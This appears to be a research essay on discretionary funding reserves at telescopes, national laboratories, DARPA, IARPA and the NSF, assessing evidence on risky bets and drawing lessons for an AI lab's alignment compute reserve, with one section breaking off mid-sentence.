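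A working group can still recommend a contentious project. The Frontier Fields programme used 840 orbits to observe six clusters of galaxies, whose gravity magnifies and distorts the images of galaxies behind them. Some astronomers doubted that they could correct for the distortion well enough, so STScI commissioned models from several research groups to test how reliable the results were.

Consultation can also slow a director down. A recent working group considered how Webb might look for short-lived events in the early universe, but agreed on none of its several options. In 1995, Williams faced a split committee and made his own choice the next day. STScI's current director, Jennifer Lotz, has appointed a second working group to study whether the options are feasible. That may lead to a better programme, but the more a director defers to working groups, the more the reserve will go to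 projects a panel would have chosen.

Review panels have selected the projects for some discretionary time. In 2023 Nancy Levenson, then the director, offered up to 750 discretionary orbits along with up to 750 from the main competition, and the regular committee recommended two very large programmes for them. Using the regular committee makes sense if the only problem with the normal process is that big projects lose out.

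A committee chaired by Robert Brown of STScI reached a similar view in 2000. According to *Hubble Second Decade Committee*, a summary of its reports, the annual competition was producing too few projects of 100 orbits or more, even though papers from such projects received at least three times as many citations per orbit. The committee proposed setting aside 20 to 30 percent of Hubble's orbits for large projects and choosing them through a new peer-review process. So an institution can protect large projects without giving one person discretion over them. The citation advantage may not hold everywhere, since Stoehr and colleagues found no link at ALMA between a project's length and its citations per hour.

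Astronomers don't always want more telescope time concentrated on a few problems. Beckwith raised the idea at a meeting after the Hubble Ultra Deep Field, a deeper successor to the 1995 image. Cowen reported in Science News that the astronomers there said no when asked whether Hubble should dedicate a lot of time to one or two compelling problems.

### What paper counts miss

Reid gives the number of papers associated with each large programme as of May 2026. The last column below shows the number of papers per discretionary orbit.

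| Programme | Observations | Discretionary orbits | Papers | Papers per 100 orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble Deep Field | 1995 | 150 | 207 | 138 |
| Hubble Deep Field South | 1998 | 177 | 150 | 85 |
| Hubble Ultra Deep Field | 2003–2004 | 410 | 273 | 67 |
| Early science with a new camera | 2009 | 212 | 335 | 158 |
| Frontier Fields | 2013–2017 | 840 | 435 | 52 |
| Yearly monitoring of the outer planets | 2014 onwards | 480 | 71 | 15 |
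| Search for Arrokoth | 2014 | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| ULLYSES | 2020–2023 | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5 |

The search for Arrokoth was almost worthless by this measure, but NASA's New Horizons spacecraft could not have visited the object without it. The spacecraft was on its way to Pluto, and its team needed a second object to visit afterwards. Such objects are extremely faint, and Hubble was crucial to finding one against a crowded background of stars. The director at the time, Matt Mountain, contributed 60 of the search's 194 orbits. The search found three candidates, and in January 2019 New Horizons flew past one of them, an icy body a few tens of kilometres long that is now called Arrokoth.

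ULLYSES is harder to judge. It is a reference library of ultraviolet spectra of stars, and Reid says it has received more time than any other strategic programme so far. It has the lowest rate in the table, but its observations finished only in 2023, while astronomers have had thirty years to use the Deep Field. Reference data may also take longer to lead to papers. To tell whether ULLYSES is less productive or just newer, we would need to know how many papers the older programmes had produced at the same age, but Reid gives only the totals.

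The programme with the highest rate involved little risk. A committee of 21 scientists had advised on a new Hubble camera, most of them for a decade, without the guaranteed observing time that normally comes with such work. Mountain gave them a block of discretionary time in recognition of their service, and they used the camera to study how stars form in galaxies near and far. Astronomers clearly found the data useful. But since time given as thanks can produce the highest rate, paper counts can't show how well directors choose risky projects. Reid also gives no figures for ordinary Hubble programmes of similar size, so there is no comparison group.

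### ALMA's comparison with ordinary projects

Stoehr and colleagues examined all 4,190 refereed papers that used ALMA data between 2012 and 2024, and traced them back to the projects that collected the data. Among projects observed by the end of 2021, 68 percent of discretionary ones had led to at least one paper, compared with 69 percent of standard ones. The published discretionary projects attracted markedly more citations than the standard ones, both per project and per hour of observing.

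This suggests that directors allocated their telescope time at least as productively as the panels did, but it is not much evidence about risky bets. Stoehr and colleagues say that ALMA's discretionary time has typically gone to following up unexpected discoveries of high interest. Many astronomers want to know more about such discoveries, so the first good observations are likely to be widely cited. A director who grants time for these observations is backing work that most experts already think is worth doing.

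ALMA's ordinary competition provides a rough check on this explanation, because it also accepts proposals to observe sudden events that haven't happened yet, such as a future supernova or comet. Only 59 percent of these projects led to a paper, and their citations per hour were close to those of standard projects, so sudden events don't automatically attract extra citations. The difference is probably that a panel has to guess months ahead which kinds of event will matter, while a director can wait until something interesting has happened. That is an advantage of holding resources back, but it doesn't depend on backing unlikely ideas.

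Two details of the comparison slightly favour discretionary projects. The citation figures leave out projects that never led to a paper, so complete failures don't lower the average. ALMA also gave discretionary teams six months of private access to their data instead of the usual twelve, and since 2025 has normally given them no private access, so other researchers can use the data sooner.

### The missing failures

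If directors regularly backed projects that were unlikely to succeed, there should be many failures. Reid, writing in STScI's own newsletter, doesn't describe any of the large programmes as a failure. The closest examples he gives are the slow start of ULLYSES and the working group that couldn't agree.

Even celebrated programmes left some questions open. Astronomers hoped the Ultra Deep Field would show whether early galaxies gave off enough ultraviolet light to strip the electrons from the hydrogen between them. Beckwith told *Astronomy* magazine in 2004 that two groups had concluded that they did and one that they did not, and that the uncertainties were large enough to support either answer. The 273 papers that followed show that the programme was still productive.

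The smaller awards should include more disappointments. Nearly a third of ALMA's discretionary projects had produced no paper, but that doesn't mean their ideas were wrong. *The ESO Survey of Non-Publishing Programmes* (Patat, Boffin and colleagues, 2017) asked astronomers why they had published nothing from their time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes. Of 2,716 programmes, 47 percent had no paper. Null or inconclusive results made up only about 12 percent of the reasons given, half as many as "still working on the data". Bad weather, incomplete observations and a lack of staff or money accounted for many of the rest. The true share of null results may be higher, since astronomers may not like to admit them.

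Taken at face value, those figures imply that only about 6 percent of all the programmes went unpublished because the observations found nothing or were inconclusive. Telescope time is fairly low-risk by the standards of research, because a working telescope nearly always records something and the archive keeps it for others to use. An alignment experiment with a 5 percent chance of success may leave nothing useful behind, so a compute reserve would probably have a much worse-looking record than Hubble's even if it were equally well run.

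Patat and colleagues did not include discretionary programmes in their sample. ALMA sends out a similar questionnaire, and 6 percent of those who replied said their data did not contain the science they had expected, but Stoehr and colleagues don't report the discretionary projects separately. Either observatory could probably work out how often its director's gambles fail if it recorded beforehand which awards the director considered gambles, then asked the astronomers who received discretionary time the same question.

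## Discretionary computer time and research money at US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and lets each centre's director set aside part of the machine time, typically about 10 percent. This is probably the closest existing match to a reserve of AI compute. Frontier, the largest machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,856 nodes, each with four graphics processors, the type of chip AI labs use to train models. The department also lets its laboratories spend about $1 billion a year on research they choose themselves.

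### How the department divides machine time

The centres measure machine time in node-hours (one node running for one hour). The largest share of time on each of Frontier and Argonne's Aurora goes to INCITE, a yearly competition for very large projects. Peer reviewers judge the science, staff at each centre judge whether the team's code is ready, and a committee picks the winners. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre, reports that the committee received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours across three machines. For comparison, Frontier's users used a total of about 72 million node-hours in 2024.

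The department's computing research office manages a second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which supports projects of interest to the department. The director's share is in addition to these two programmes. At NERSC, the department's centre in Berkeley, California, by contrast, most computer time goes to research that serves the department's mission, and the department's programme managers choose the projects.

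The shares for Oak Ridge come from Shankar's *Welcome* (August 2025), and those for Argonne come from Martin's *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (April 2025). The Berkeley figures come from NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

| Centre | INCITE | ALCC | Director | Mission science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Argonne | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| NERSC | – | 10% | 10% | 80% |

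These shares vary. Five months before the April talk, Martin (2024), in *ALCF Resources*, had put the director's share and ALCC's at 20 percent each. For 2026–27, DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers ALCC 10 to 30 percent of each machine. Actual use can also differ from the planned shares. On Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine, discretionary projects used about 23 percent of the hours that the three programmes received in 2024, according to figures from ALCF, the Argonne centre.

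### High-risk work needs a sponsor

Argonne sends its high-risk simulations to ALCC, but an unlikely idea can get computer time there only if the project already has funding from another source, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. Applicants must also name a programme manager or sponsor, and a project without the sponsor's input "will not be competitive". The department may reject a proposal without review if it has no recognised funding source.

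So the risk ALCC accepts is mostly that a simulation won't work out, in research that someone has already agreed to fund. A researcher whose idea every funder had refused couldn't get time through ALCC. INCITE reserves 10 percent of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, but that reserve is based on career stage rather than the kind of idea. An idea without backers would probably have to get its time on these machines from the director's share.

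### What directors' time is for

Code that runs well on a university's computers often needs a lot of work before it can use thousands of graphics processors at once. INCITE takes readiness into account, so a team may need to use a machine before it can win an allocation on it. The directors' reserves exist largely to solve this problem. According to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, discretionary projects are "dedicated to leadership computing preparation", scaling codes for INCITE and ALCC, and improving performance. In 2013, Argonne's ALCF already described its discretionary time as primarily a "first step" towards the two larger programmes.

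The name is also a little misleading, because the director doesn't necessarily decide alone. At Oak Ridge, a council and independent referees review and approve the requests. At Argonne, an allocations committee of staff from several teams considers each project's goals and whether it is ready to use the machine.

NERSC's reserve is closer to personal discretion. The centre uses it for "strategic, innovative, and challenging research", and applicants need a prior arrangement. Researchers without one can ask for an exploratory award, but these are limited to 250 node-hours on ordinary processors. Before granting one, NERSC consults the department's programme managers about the project's chances of later winning a normal award. This is a sensible way to find future users, but it disadvantages anyone whose idea the programme managers would never support.

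The best evidence on how a centre uses this time comes from Oak Ridge. In its operational assessment for 2024, OLCF gives three goals for the director's programme: preparing users for the big competitions, bringing in new researchers through "new and nontraditional research topics", and supporting partnerships that advance the laboratory's and the department's strategies. The second goal could cover unlikely ideas. An appendix lists every discretionary project, about 200 of them on Frontier, with the hours each used.

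Many of the titles describe preparation, such as scaling tests, benchmarking, or getting ready for INCITE. More than 80 of the projects used fewer than 100 node-hours, though some may have started late in the year. The hours themselves went mostly to a handful of large projects. Four of them took about 64 percent of the 6.8 million discretionary node-hours on Frontier:

- an AI model for weather and climate, led from Oak Ridge itself (1.9 million)
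- molecular dynamics simulations for materials science, led from Los Alamos (1.0 million)
- quantum chemistry for drug discovery (0.8 million)
- an astrophysics project called Cholla (0.6 million)

Most of the projects look like preparation, but most of the hours went to a few big efforts. Neither group looks much like a collection of long shots, though titles are a poor guide. The list doesn't record whether a project had lost in another competition or what experts thought of its chances, so we can't tell from it how much of the reserve went to ideas that a panel would have refused.

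Some of the work went well. A team led by David Keyes at KAUST, a Saudi university, used about 169,000 discretionary node-hours on Frontier, and KAUST's climate emulator won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing. But Keyes's project was also allocated more than 200,000 node-hours on Summit, Oak Ridge's older machine, so it had plenty of support.

The project on the list closest to alignment research is probably a Georgia Tech one on formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves as specified. It used about 42,000 node-hours, more than three times its listed allocation. That was only 0.6 percent of the discretionary total, but a lot of computing for a project that started with a small award.

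The evidence from the supercomputers suggests that a reserve for preparation gets used for preparation, but it doesn't show that discretionary reserves drift towards safe work. The centres wrote that purpose into their rules and have largely stuck to it. Oak Ridge's goal of supporting nontraditional topics is more informative, because the centre sets aside no share of the hours for it. The department asks the centre each year whether it used its discretionary time reasonably and effectively, and the centre can truthfully answer yes without having backed any idea that most experts expected to fail. An AI lab that copied these rules would probably get more outside researchers who can run experiments on a large cluster, but not necessarily any unlikely research.

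### Taking back unused hours

Centres can't save idle node-hours for later, so they watch for projects that fall behind. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out how ALCC cut the allocations of such projects in the 2024–25 cycle, which began in July. A project that had used less than 10 percent of its hours by 15 January lost a quarter of its unused balance, so a team that had used 50,000 of its million node-hours would lose 237,500. A project that had used between 10 and 25 percent lost 15 percent of its unused balance. Teams got three reminders and could ask in writing for an exemption. The department has said it will enforce a mid-cycle reduction again in 2026–27.

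Such rules make sense because projects use their hours at different rates. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that at the start of April 2024, only 27 percent of projects were on pace to use at least 90 percent of their initial award by the end of the year, while 7 percent had already used that much. Without some redistribution, projects that had nearly used up their awards would have had to wait while slower projects' hours went unused.

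Still, the rule fits some kinds of research badly. Suppose an alignment team runs a small experiment in August, gets a strange result, spends the autumn working out what it means, and plans its big run for February. On 15 January, its usage looks the same as that of a team that has lost interest, or of one that found in its first week that its idea doesn't work and sensibly stopped. The easiest way for a team to keep its hours is to run something large early, even if it hasn't worked out what to run.

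It's less clear how often this happens in practice. Argonne reported that of 12 ALCC projects with time on Polaris in 2023–24, only three used more than 98 percent of their allocation and four used less than 6 percent. ALCF's explanations for underuse among ALCC projects included teams being busy on other computers, code that was never ready, and changing priorities. It didn't mention ideas that had failed or needed more thought. In one case the centre gave a researcher extra time because the original award was too small to be useful, but by then the researcher had moved on. On this evidence the rule mostly affects teams that are unprepared or distracted, though nobody seems to have checked whether it affects risky projects more than others.

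The centres also reward teams that use their computer time quickly. At Argonne, an INCITE or ALCC project that uses up its allocation early can keep running its largest jobs at normal priority until it reaches 125 percent of that allocation. Oak Ridge similarly relaxed its penalties for INCITE projects in late 2024. These policies keep the machines busy and favour teams that already know what they want to run.

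NERSC reduces allocations more gently. It bases the reductions on the quarterly usage that each team predicted in its proposal, so a project can plan a slow start without losing anything. It also exempts projects in the Director's Reserve from the standard reductions, although it may still cut them at its discretion.

A discretionary allocation doesn't guarantee computer time. ALCF allocated about 2.9 million discretionary node-hours on Polaris in 2024, and projects used just under 1 million. The centre deliberately allocates more time than it has because it expects some teams not to use their share. But it also runs most discretionary jobs at a lower priority than INCITE and ALCC jobs, so some teams may have wanted to use their hours but been unable to because their jobs were stuck in the queue. An AI lab could likewise announce a generous reserve for alignment research and deliver much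 less by giving those experiments lower priority than all its other work.

### Laboratory Directed Research and Development

The department's laboratories also set aside money for projects that their own staff propose. Under Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), each laboratory funds these projects by adding a charge to the cost of nearly all its work. The practice goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted laboratories to choose some of their own work so that they could respond to new science and keep their best people.

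The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) counts 2,648 discretionary research projects at 17 laboratories. They cost $1.01 billion, or about $380,000 per project for the year, which was 4.25 percent of the laboratories' cost base. Two-thirds of the money went to the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Spending on these projects ranged from 0.7 percent of costs at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, to 5.9 percent at Livermore.

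Congress limits the amount. DOE Office of Science's *Legislative History* quotes a 2014 law that set a general cap of 6 percent of the funds the department provides to its contractor-run laboratories, down from 8 percent. A separate provision covers money for national security work at the weapons laboratories. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*, dates from December 2025 and requires the department to provide between 5 and 7 percent of that money. The minimum is unusual, and it prevents the department from spending the reserve on something else. The provision defines the research as "of a creative and innovative nature" and leaves the selection to the laboratory's director.

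In practice, the director shares funding decisions with others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 170 submissions for fiscal year 2026 and had funded 113 of them by December, for $25.7 million, according to its *LDRD Program Announces FY26 Projects* (2025). The laboratory's scientific leadership reviewed each submission under one of three tracks: collaborations across research areas, early-career researchers, and the priorities of each area. The department must then agree to each project before work starts, to ensure that it complies with policy.

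A success rate of two in three is very high for research funding. It might be because Berkeley's leaders are willing to take chances, or equally because staff propose only what they know their leaders want, and the figures can't show which.

Los Alamos spends 5 to 6 percent of its operating budget on LDRD, and its *FY24 LDRD Annual Report Overview* credits the programme with the origins of more than half the laboratory's patents that year and six R&D 100 awards, which recognise new technologies. LDRD's share of patents is so much larger than its share of the budget partly because much of the rest of the budget pays for work that isn't meant to produce patents, such as looking after nuclear weapons. A fairer test of the programme would compare LDRD projects with research of similar size that the department had chosen in the usual way. The patents also don't show how many of the projects seemed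 unlikely to work at the start.

Government criticism has focused on who pays. In 2003 a House committee objected to what it called the LDRD "tax", partly because laboratories were pooling defence and civilian money, which Congress keeps separate. Other federal agencies also pay the charge when they hire a laboratory, and they must sign a statement that the research benefits them and is consistent with the laws that provide their budgets. The committee's investigators found that only slightly more than half of these customers could reliably certify that it was consistent with those laws. Most signed anyway, because they saw no real alternative.

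The committee considered changing the arrangement while it waited for a review by Congress's auditors, but the laboratories still raise the money through overhead. They now also check that LDRD projects are relevant to the missions of the customers who paid for them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint, but it gives laboratories another reason to choose research that is easy to justify to a sponsor. An AI lab that funded an alignment reserve by taking a share of every team's compute could expect similar complaints and pressure to show each team what it was getting in return.

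The committee also said that the department's annual report on LDRD was of little value in resolving its concerns. The current report still mainly covers finances, so Congress can check that each laboratory stayed under its cap much more easily than it can find out how the riskier projects turned out.

LDRD offers some evidence of drift, because its legal purpose is creative research, not preparation. In fiscal year 2024, Los Alamos deliberately moved more of its LDRD money into Director's Initiatives, which support the laboratory's existing commitments and other "near-term priorities". This is one laboratory in one year, and a near-term project can still be risky. But the rules didn't stop the director from doing this, and an AI lab's leaders would probably feel the same pressure whenever a product or safety deadline was close.

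## DARPA seedlings

Los Alamos could move its discretionary money towards near-term priorities partly because almost any research can count as creative. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, has a more specific purpose for its smallest projects, which it calls seedlings. It uses them to find out whether an idea that sounds implausible deserves a full research programme.

DARPA's 2017 guide for applicants describes a typical seedling as a project of three to nine months in which very few people try to answer one specific question. DARPA hopes the project will turn "disbelief" in the idea behind it into "mere doubt", but doesn't expect it to prove that the idea works. Because DARPA has no interest in small improvements, it assumes that people will still have doubts about a worthwhile programme when it begins.

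### How a seedling starts and ends

A seedling needs the support of a programme manager, an official who chooses, funds and can stop research projects. DARPA usually hires its managers for three to five years, often from universities, companies or defence laboratories. A researcher can discuss an idea with a manager, then send a two-page summary, which DARPA circulates to every manager in the relevant office. The researcher seems to need one interested manager rather than a majority, much like an applicant under a golden ticket scheme.

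If the seedling goes well, the manager can propose a full programme, usually made up of several projects with shared goals, a deadline and a budget. Managers have less freedom at this stage. Cheney and Van Atta explain in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that managers must convince the head of their office and then DARPA's director. They must also answer a standard list of questions, including what the risks are and which "exams" will show whether the programme is succeeding. DARPA then announces the programme and invites proposals. If the seedling goes badly, nobody has to cancel it, because it was due to end anyway.

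Topological data analysis, a way of finding patterns in the shape of large data sets, went through this process in the early 2000s. In the seedling, the method revealed patterns that existing methods had missed, and a manager named Mann used the results to win the director's approval for a multi-year programme. The method also seemed useful against terrorism, which helped.

But Mann had a stake in the outcome. An earlier manager had recruited him to DARPA partly with the prospect of a larger programme on this subject, and Mann later became a vice president of a company built on the method. The results may have been as good as they looked, but a manager who already wants a programme has a reason to judge its seedling generously.

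Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that DARPA's model suits research with a practical mission, on young technologies, in fields where the existing innovation system works badly. Alignment research arguably fits that description. But according to the Good Science Project, many officials at the National Science Foundation seem uncomfortable using a similar freedom to award exploratory grants without outside reviewers.

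### The arithmetic of testing cheaply first

Suppose an alignment idea has a 2 percent chance of working. A full test costs 100 units of compute, and success is worth 3,000. The expected net value of funding the full test outright is

0.02 × 3,000 − 100 = −40

so a lab should refuse. Now suppose the lab can run a seedling that costs 5. It passes 80 percent of the ideas that would work and 10 percent of those that wouldn't.

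Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas of this kind, of which 20 would work. Sixteen of the 20 good ideas and 98 of the 980 bad ones pass their seedlings, so the lab runs 114 full tests, and 16 of them, or about 14 percent, succeed. The seedlings use 5,000 units and the full tests use 11,400, while the successes are worth 48,000. The net gain is 31,600, or about 32 per idea, even though the lab has rejected four good ideas.

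An idea that passes still has about six chances in seven of failing, which is a reasonable picture of "mere doubt".

In general, let p be the idea's chance of working, s the share of good ideas that pass and f the share of bad ideas that pass. If the seedling costs c, the full test costs C and success is worth V, the expected net value of the plan is

p × s × V − [p × s + (1 − p) × f] × C − c

The table shows what happens to the same 2 percent idea when the seedling is less accurate, assuming the lab runs a full test on everything that passes.

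| Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Net value per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | +32 |
| 80% | 30% | 5.2% | +12 |
| 80% | 50% | 3.2% | −8 |
| 40% | 10% | 7.5% | +8 |
| 40% | 30% | 2.6% | −11 |

A full test is worth running only if the chance of success is above 3.3 percent (100 divided by 3,000). Passing a seedling that half of bad ideas also pass doesn't raise the chance that far, so the lab should turn the idea down whatever the result, and running the seedling wastes compute.

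Passing bad ideas does much more damage than rejecting good ones. If the seedling still passes only 10 percent of bad ideas, it needs to pass just 26 percent of good ones for the plan to break even. But if it passes 80 percent of good ideas, the plan starts to lose money once more than about 42 percent of bad ones also pass. Nearly all the ideas are bad, so a lenient test fills the expensive stage with failures. A lab that tests very unlikely ideas should therefore make its seedlings fairly strict, even though it will lose some good ideas.

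A seedling doesn't have to be very cheap, either. With the original accuracy, the plan would remain worthwhile until the seedling cost almost 37, more than a third of the price of the full test.

For more promising ideas, running a seedling first can lower the expected value. If an idea has a 20 percent chance of working, a full test has an expected net value of 500, but running the seedling first lowers that to 451 because it rejects a fifth of the good ideas. Under these assumptions, a lab that has the resources for the full test should skip the seedling once the chance of success is above about 13 percent.

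These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how accurate cheap tests of alignment ideas are. The obvious cheap test is an experiment on a small model, which could produce both kinds of error. A good idea may fail because the small model doesn't show the relevant behaviour, and a method that passes may later fail on a more capable model. The arithmetic suggests that the second error, besides being more dangerous, would usually be more expensive.

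Researchers can also learn to pass the test. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) describes a 1980s DARPA project to build a self-driving vehicle. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA to define intermediate benchmarks, then found ways to meet them with as little advanced technology as possible. Because DARPA had divided the project into phases, it could drop the company after the first one. An alignment team under pressure to pass its seedling might similarly choose, perhaps without meaning to, the one measure on which its method looks good.

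### What the famous successes leave out

DARPA helped to create the internet and stealth aircraft, and people often cite such successes as evidence for its methods. But nobody seems to have published the share of its seedlings that led to programmes, or how those programmes turned out. Cheney and Van Atta studied the origins of nine well-known programmes. They acknowledge that they favoured cases with information that was easy to get, and DARPA, like most organisations, publicises its successes more than its failures. Their study can therefore help explain how DARPA works, but it can't be used to estimate how often its programmes succeed.

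DARPA's stealth aircraft program succeeded, but its cheap early studies almost left out the company whose design it eventually built. In the mid-1970s, DARPA paid several companies for small studies of how to make an aircraft much harder to detect by radar. It didn't originally invite Lockheed, because it didn't consider the company active in tactical aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project and asked to take part without payment, and DARPA's director agreed. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed's test aircraft flew successfully in 1977 and led to the F-117A.

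The stealth project is also a poor example of a lone manager backing an unlikely idea. The concept came from a Pentagon official, and senior civilians in the Defense Department supported it against a sceptical Air Force.

DARPA also funded research less formally at the time of its older successes. Gilliam writes that in the 1960s and 1970s, a manager in its computing office could phone a researcher, agree on a project and more or less approve it before the proposal arrived. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was running nine months after DARPA awarded the contract. A 1984 law limited contact between officials and potential contractors and required much more formal competition. Funding increasingly took months instead of days or weeks.

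Managers disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Losleben said he had twice his earlier budget but was accomplishing less, because he had lost the freedom to build a programme with the research community. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget had more than tripled, thought the extra money was worth the paperwork. Researchers in computing departments that DARPA didn't favour also complained that the informal system overlooked them. An AI lab would face the same choice, and a manager who funds only people they already know may never hear the least popular ideas.

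Managers' freedom has also depended on who was running the agency. Cheney and Van Atta report that Anthony Tether, DARPA's director for most of the 2000s, was closely involved in shaping many programmes, while managers at other times had very little oversight. So "the DARPA model" covers several quite different arrangements, and there are no success rates to show which worked best.

### IARPA's list and Disruptioneering

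IARPA, a similar agency for US intelligence, has left a better record of its seedlings. Its archived page *Seedling Information* lists 54. Some sound like long shots. In one, researchers hoped an analyst could search an image database by lying in a brain scanner and thinking of a picture. Others were fairly ordinary, such as a study that forecast trends in smart devices.

IARPA names a resulting programme for only two of the 54. The University of Central Florida looked for ways to automatically identify where a photograph or video was taken, and its results supported a programme called Finder. Sandia National Laboratories worked on holographic displays viewable without special glasses. Over 12 months, it made them ten times brighter, faster and more energy-efficient. IARPA used the results to set many of the measures for a programme called Synthetic Holographic Observation.

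Two out of 54 is a little under 4 percent, but this isn't a success rate, because IARPA wrote many of the entries before the work had finished and may have started other programmes without adding them to the list. The list has a "Resulting Research" field where those programmes would naturally go, but it contains only contract numbers or "N/A", and it is "N/A" even for the holographic displays.

A low rate wouldn't necessarily be bad, either. In the worked example, only about 11 percent of ideas pass the seedling, and the plan is still good. A seedling is useful if it stops a bad idea cheaply. To learn how well its seedlings worked, IARPA would need to record which ideas passed and what happened to them afterwards. It would also need to fully test a few of the ideas that failed, since otherwise it couldn't know how many good ideas it was rejecting. No entry on the list reports that an idea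 had failed.

DARPA's Defense Sciences Office has a faster scheme with the unlovely name of Disruptioneering. When it began, Army Technology reported that the office wanted projects costing $5 million or less, with a contract within 90 days. Researchers would assess a new idea for three to six months, and a further phase would last 12 to 15 months. The rules for the year to September 2026, set out in 

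## Small exploratory grants at the US National Science Foundation

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its programme officers fund small, speculative projects without outside review. The officers made these awards, called Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), alongside their main job of running NSF's ordinary grant competitions. The grants were cheap first tests, much like DARPA's seedlings, but NSF also paid for an outside evaluation of how they turned out.

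### How the grants worked

NSF created Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) after critics complained that its reviewers were too conservative. Its engineering directorate had run a similar pilot from 1987. A short assessment of the pilot concluded that its projects would have fared badly in peer review, often because researchers hadn't yet developed or tested the ideas behind them. Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* reports that in SGER's early years, applicants wrote two to five pages and could get at most $50,000. NSF later raised the limit to $200,000 and then to $400,000, though most grants stayed well below it.

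In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) count 4,972 grants totaling $284 million. They give the average as about $54,000, although their totals imply about $57,000.

Most grants began with a researcher describing an idea to an officer, who said whether it was worth writing up. When an ordinary proposal had failed in review, or looked likely to, an officer might also suggest a small application built around its most promising part. Officers often knew the idea before the application arrived. In fiscal year 2005, NSF funded 76 percent of SGER applications, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals.

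Officers could also use these grants for urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster. Wagner and Alexander say urgent projects made up less than 5 percent of the grants in any one year, but that can't be right for the period after Hurricane Katrina. They found 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title. The hurricane struck in August 2005, and their count of grants ends in 2006. NSF made only about 300 SGER grants in an average year, so hurricane research must have been a large part of the scheme for a year or so.

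### What the grantees reported

SRI International, a non-profit research company, carried out the evaluation between 2007 and 2009, with Wagner and Alexander in charge. They interviewed 20 NSF officers, searched for papers, patents and citations, and sent a survey to more than 4,000 grantees in spring 2008. About 80 percent replied, which is very high for this kind of survey.

More than half of the grantees said they had developed a new technique, tool or instrument. Several said they had shown that an idea was infeasible, which can be worth knowing. Two-thirds had used their results in an ordinary grant proposal or planned to. Among those known to have submitted one, 73 percent had won a grant, 18 percent had been rejected, and 9 percent were waiting for a decision.

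That 73 percent isn't directly comparable with NSF's usual success rate of about one in four, because the usual rate counts proposals and the survey counted researchers, who may have tried several times. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), 43 percent of the researchers who submitted at least one research proposal between 2019 and 2021 won an award. The earliest SGER grantees had 18 years to win one, rather than three. Grantees whose ideas had failed presumably didn't apply, and in some cases the officer who had backed the first project may also have handled the second proposal. Including those who never applied, at most about 40 percent of the grantees who answered the survey had won a follow-on grant.

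People usually quote the finding that more than 10 percent of the projects led to transformative results. Wagner and Alexander had expected about 10 percent to have significant outcomes and only 1 percent to have spectacular ones.

### Nanopore sequencing

One of their best cases began in the early 1990s, when two researchers explored whether a nanopore, a hole a few billionths of a metre wide, could detect genetic material. In the usual set-up, a thin membrane containing a nanopore separates two pools of salt water. A voltage drives charged particles through the hole, producing a small, steady current. When a strand of DNA passes through, it partly blocks the hole and the current drops. Longer strands generally block it for longer. If the different letters of the genetic code block the current by different amounts, a researcher can in principle read the sequence from the changes in current.

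When the lead researcher applied for an SGER grant, nobody had suggested in the refereed literature that nanopores could sequence DNA. The researcher had borrowed the idea from work that used nanopores for other purposes. The project also needed a lot of chemistry and physics, so a panel of biologists might have struggled to judge it. The NSF officer saw that success could cut the time and cost of sequencing by "several orders of magnitude".

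The team and a third researcher, from the US government's standards institute, made a membrane with nanopores and showed that it could detect RNA and DNA strands and measure their length. They had not yet read a sequence, but their paper became highly cited and many other researchers took up the method. Later projects won grants through ordinary peer review.

This is close to an ideal use of a small grant, since the first question was cheap to answer and the possible benefit was very large. It was more an idea whose chances nobody had assessed than one considered unlikely to work. The grant paid for only part of the joint work, so it deserves only part of the credit. A panel might also have approved the project, but Wagner and Alexander don't mention anyone asking one.

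### Was one in ten too good to be true?

David Lang, who runs a small-grants scheme at a non-profit called the Experiment Foundation, praises the evaluation in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* for defining transformative results rigorously. But Wagner and Alexander don't give a rule for deciding which projects counted as transformative, or say how many did. At one point they describe the 10 percent as spectacular successes that created whole new fields. Ten percent of 4,972 is about 500, and these grants surely did not create 500 new fields, so the figure probably includes much smaller advances. They also write that the balance of good and bad outcomes in a scheme like this is "beyond quantification", which is hard to reconcile with giving a percentage.

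Taken literally, the figure of one transformative result in ten grants means that each such result cost about $570,000, at $57,000 a grant. An ordinary NSF research grant in 2021 came to roughly $600,000 over three years, so NSF would have been getting a transformative result for about the price of one normal project. Part of the apparent saving comes from leaving out later grants, which often paid for the rest of the work. If only 1 percent of the grants had led to something spectacular, as the evaluators expected, each such result would have cost about $5.7 million, which might still have been a bargain.

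Much of the evidence came from people with a reason to judge the grants favorably. Grantees described their own results, sometimes more than a decade later, and officers commented on projects that they or their colleagues had chosen. The evaluators picked their showcase projects from those that a grantee or officer had described in promising terms, then used citations and other documents to check their importance. This is a sensible way to find good examples, but it can't show how common they are.

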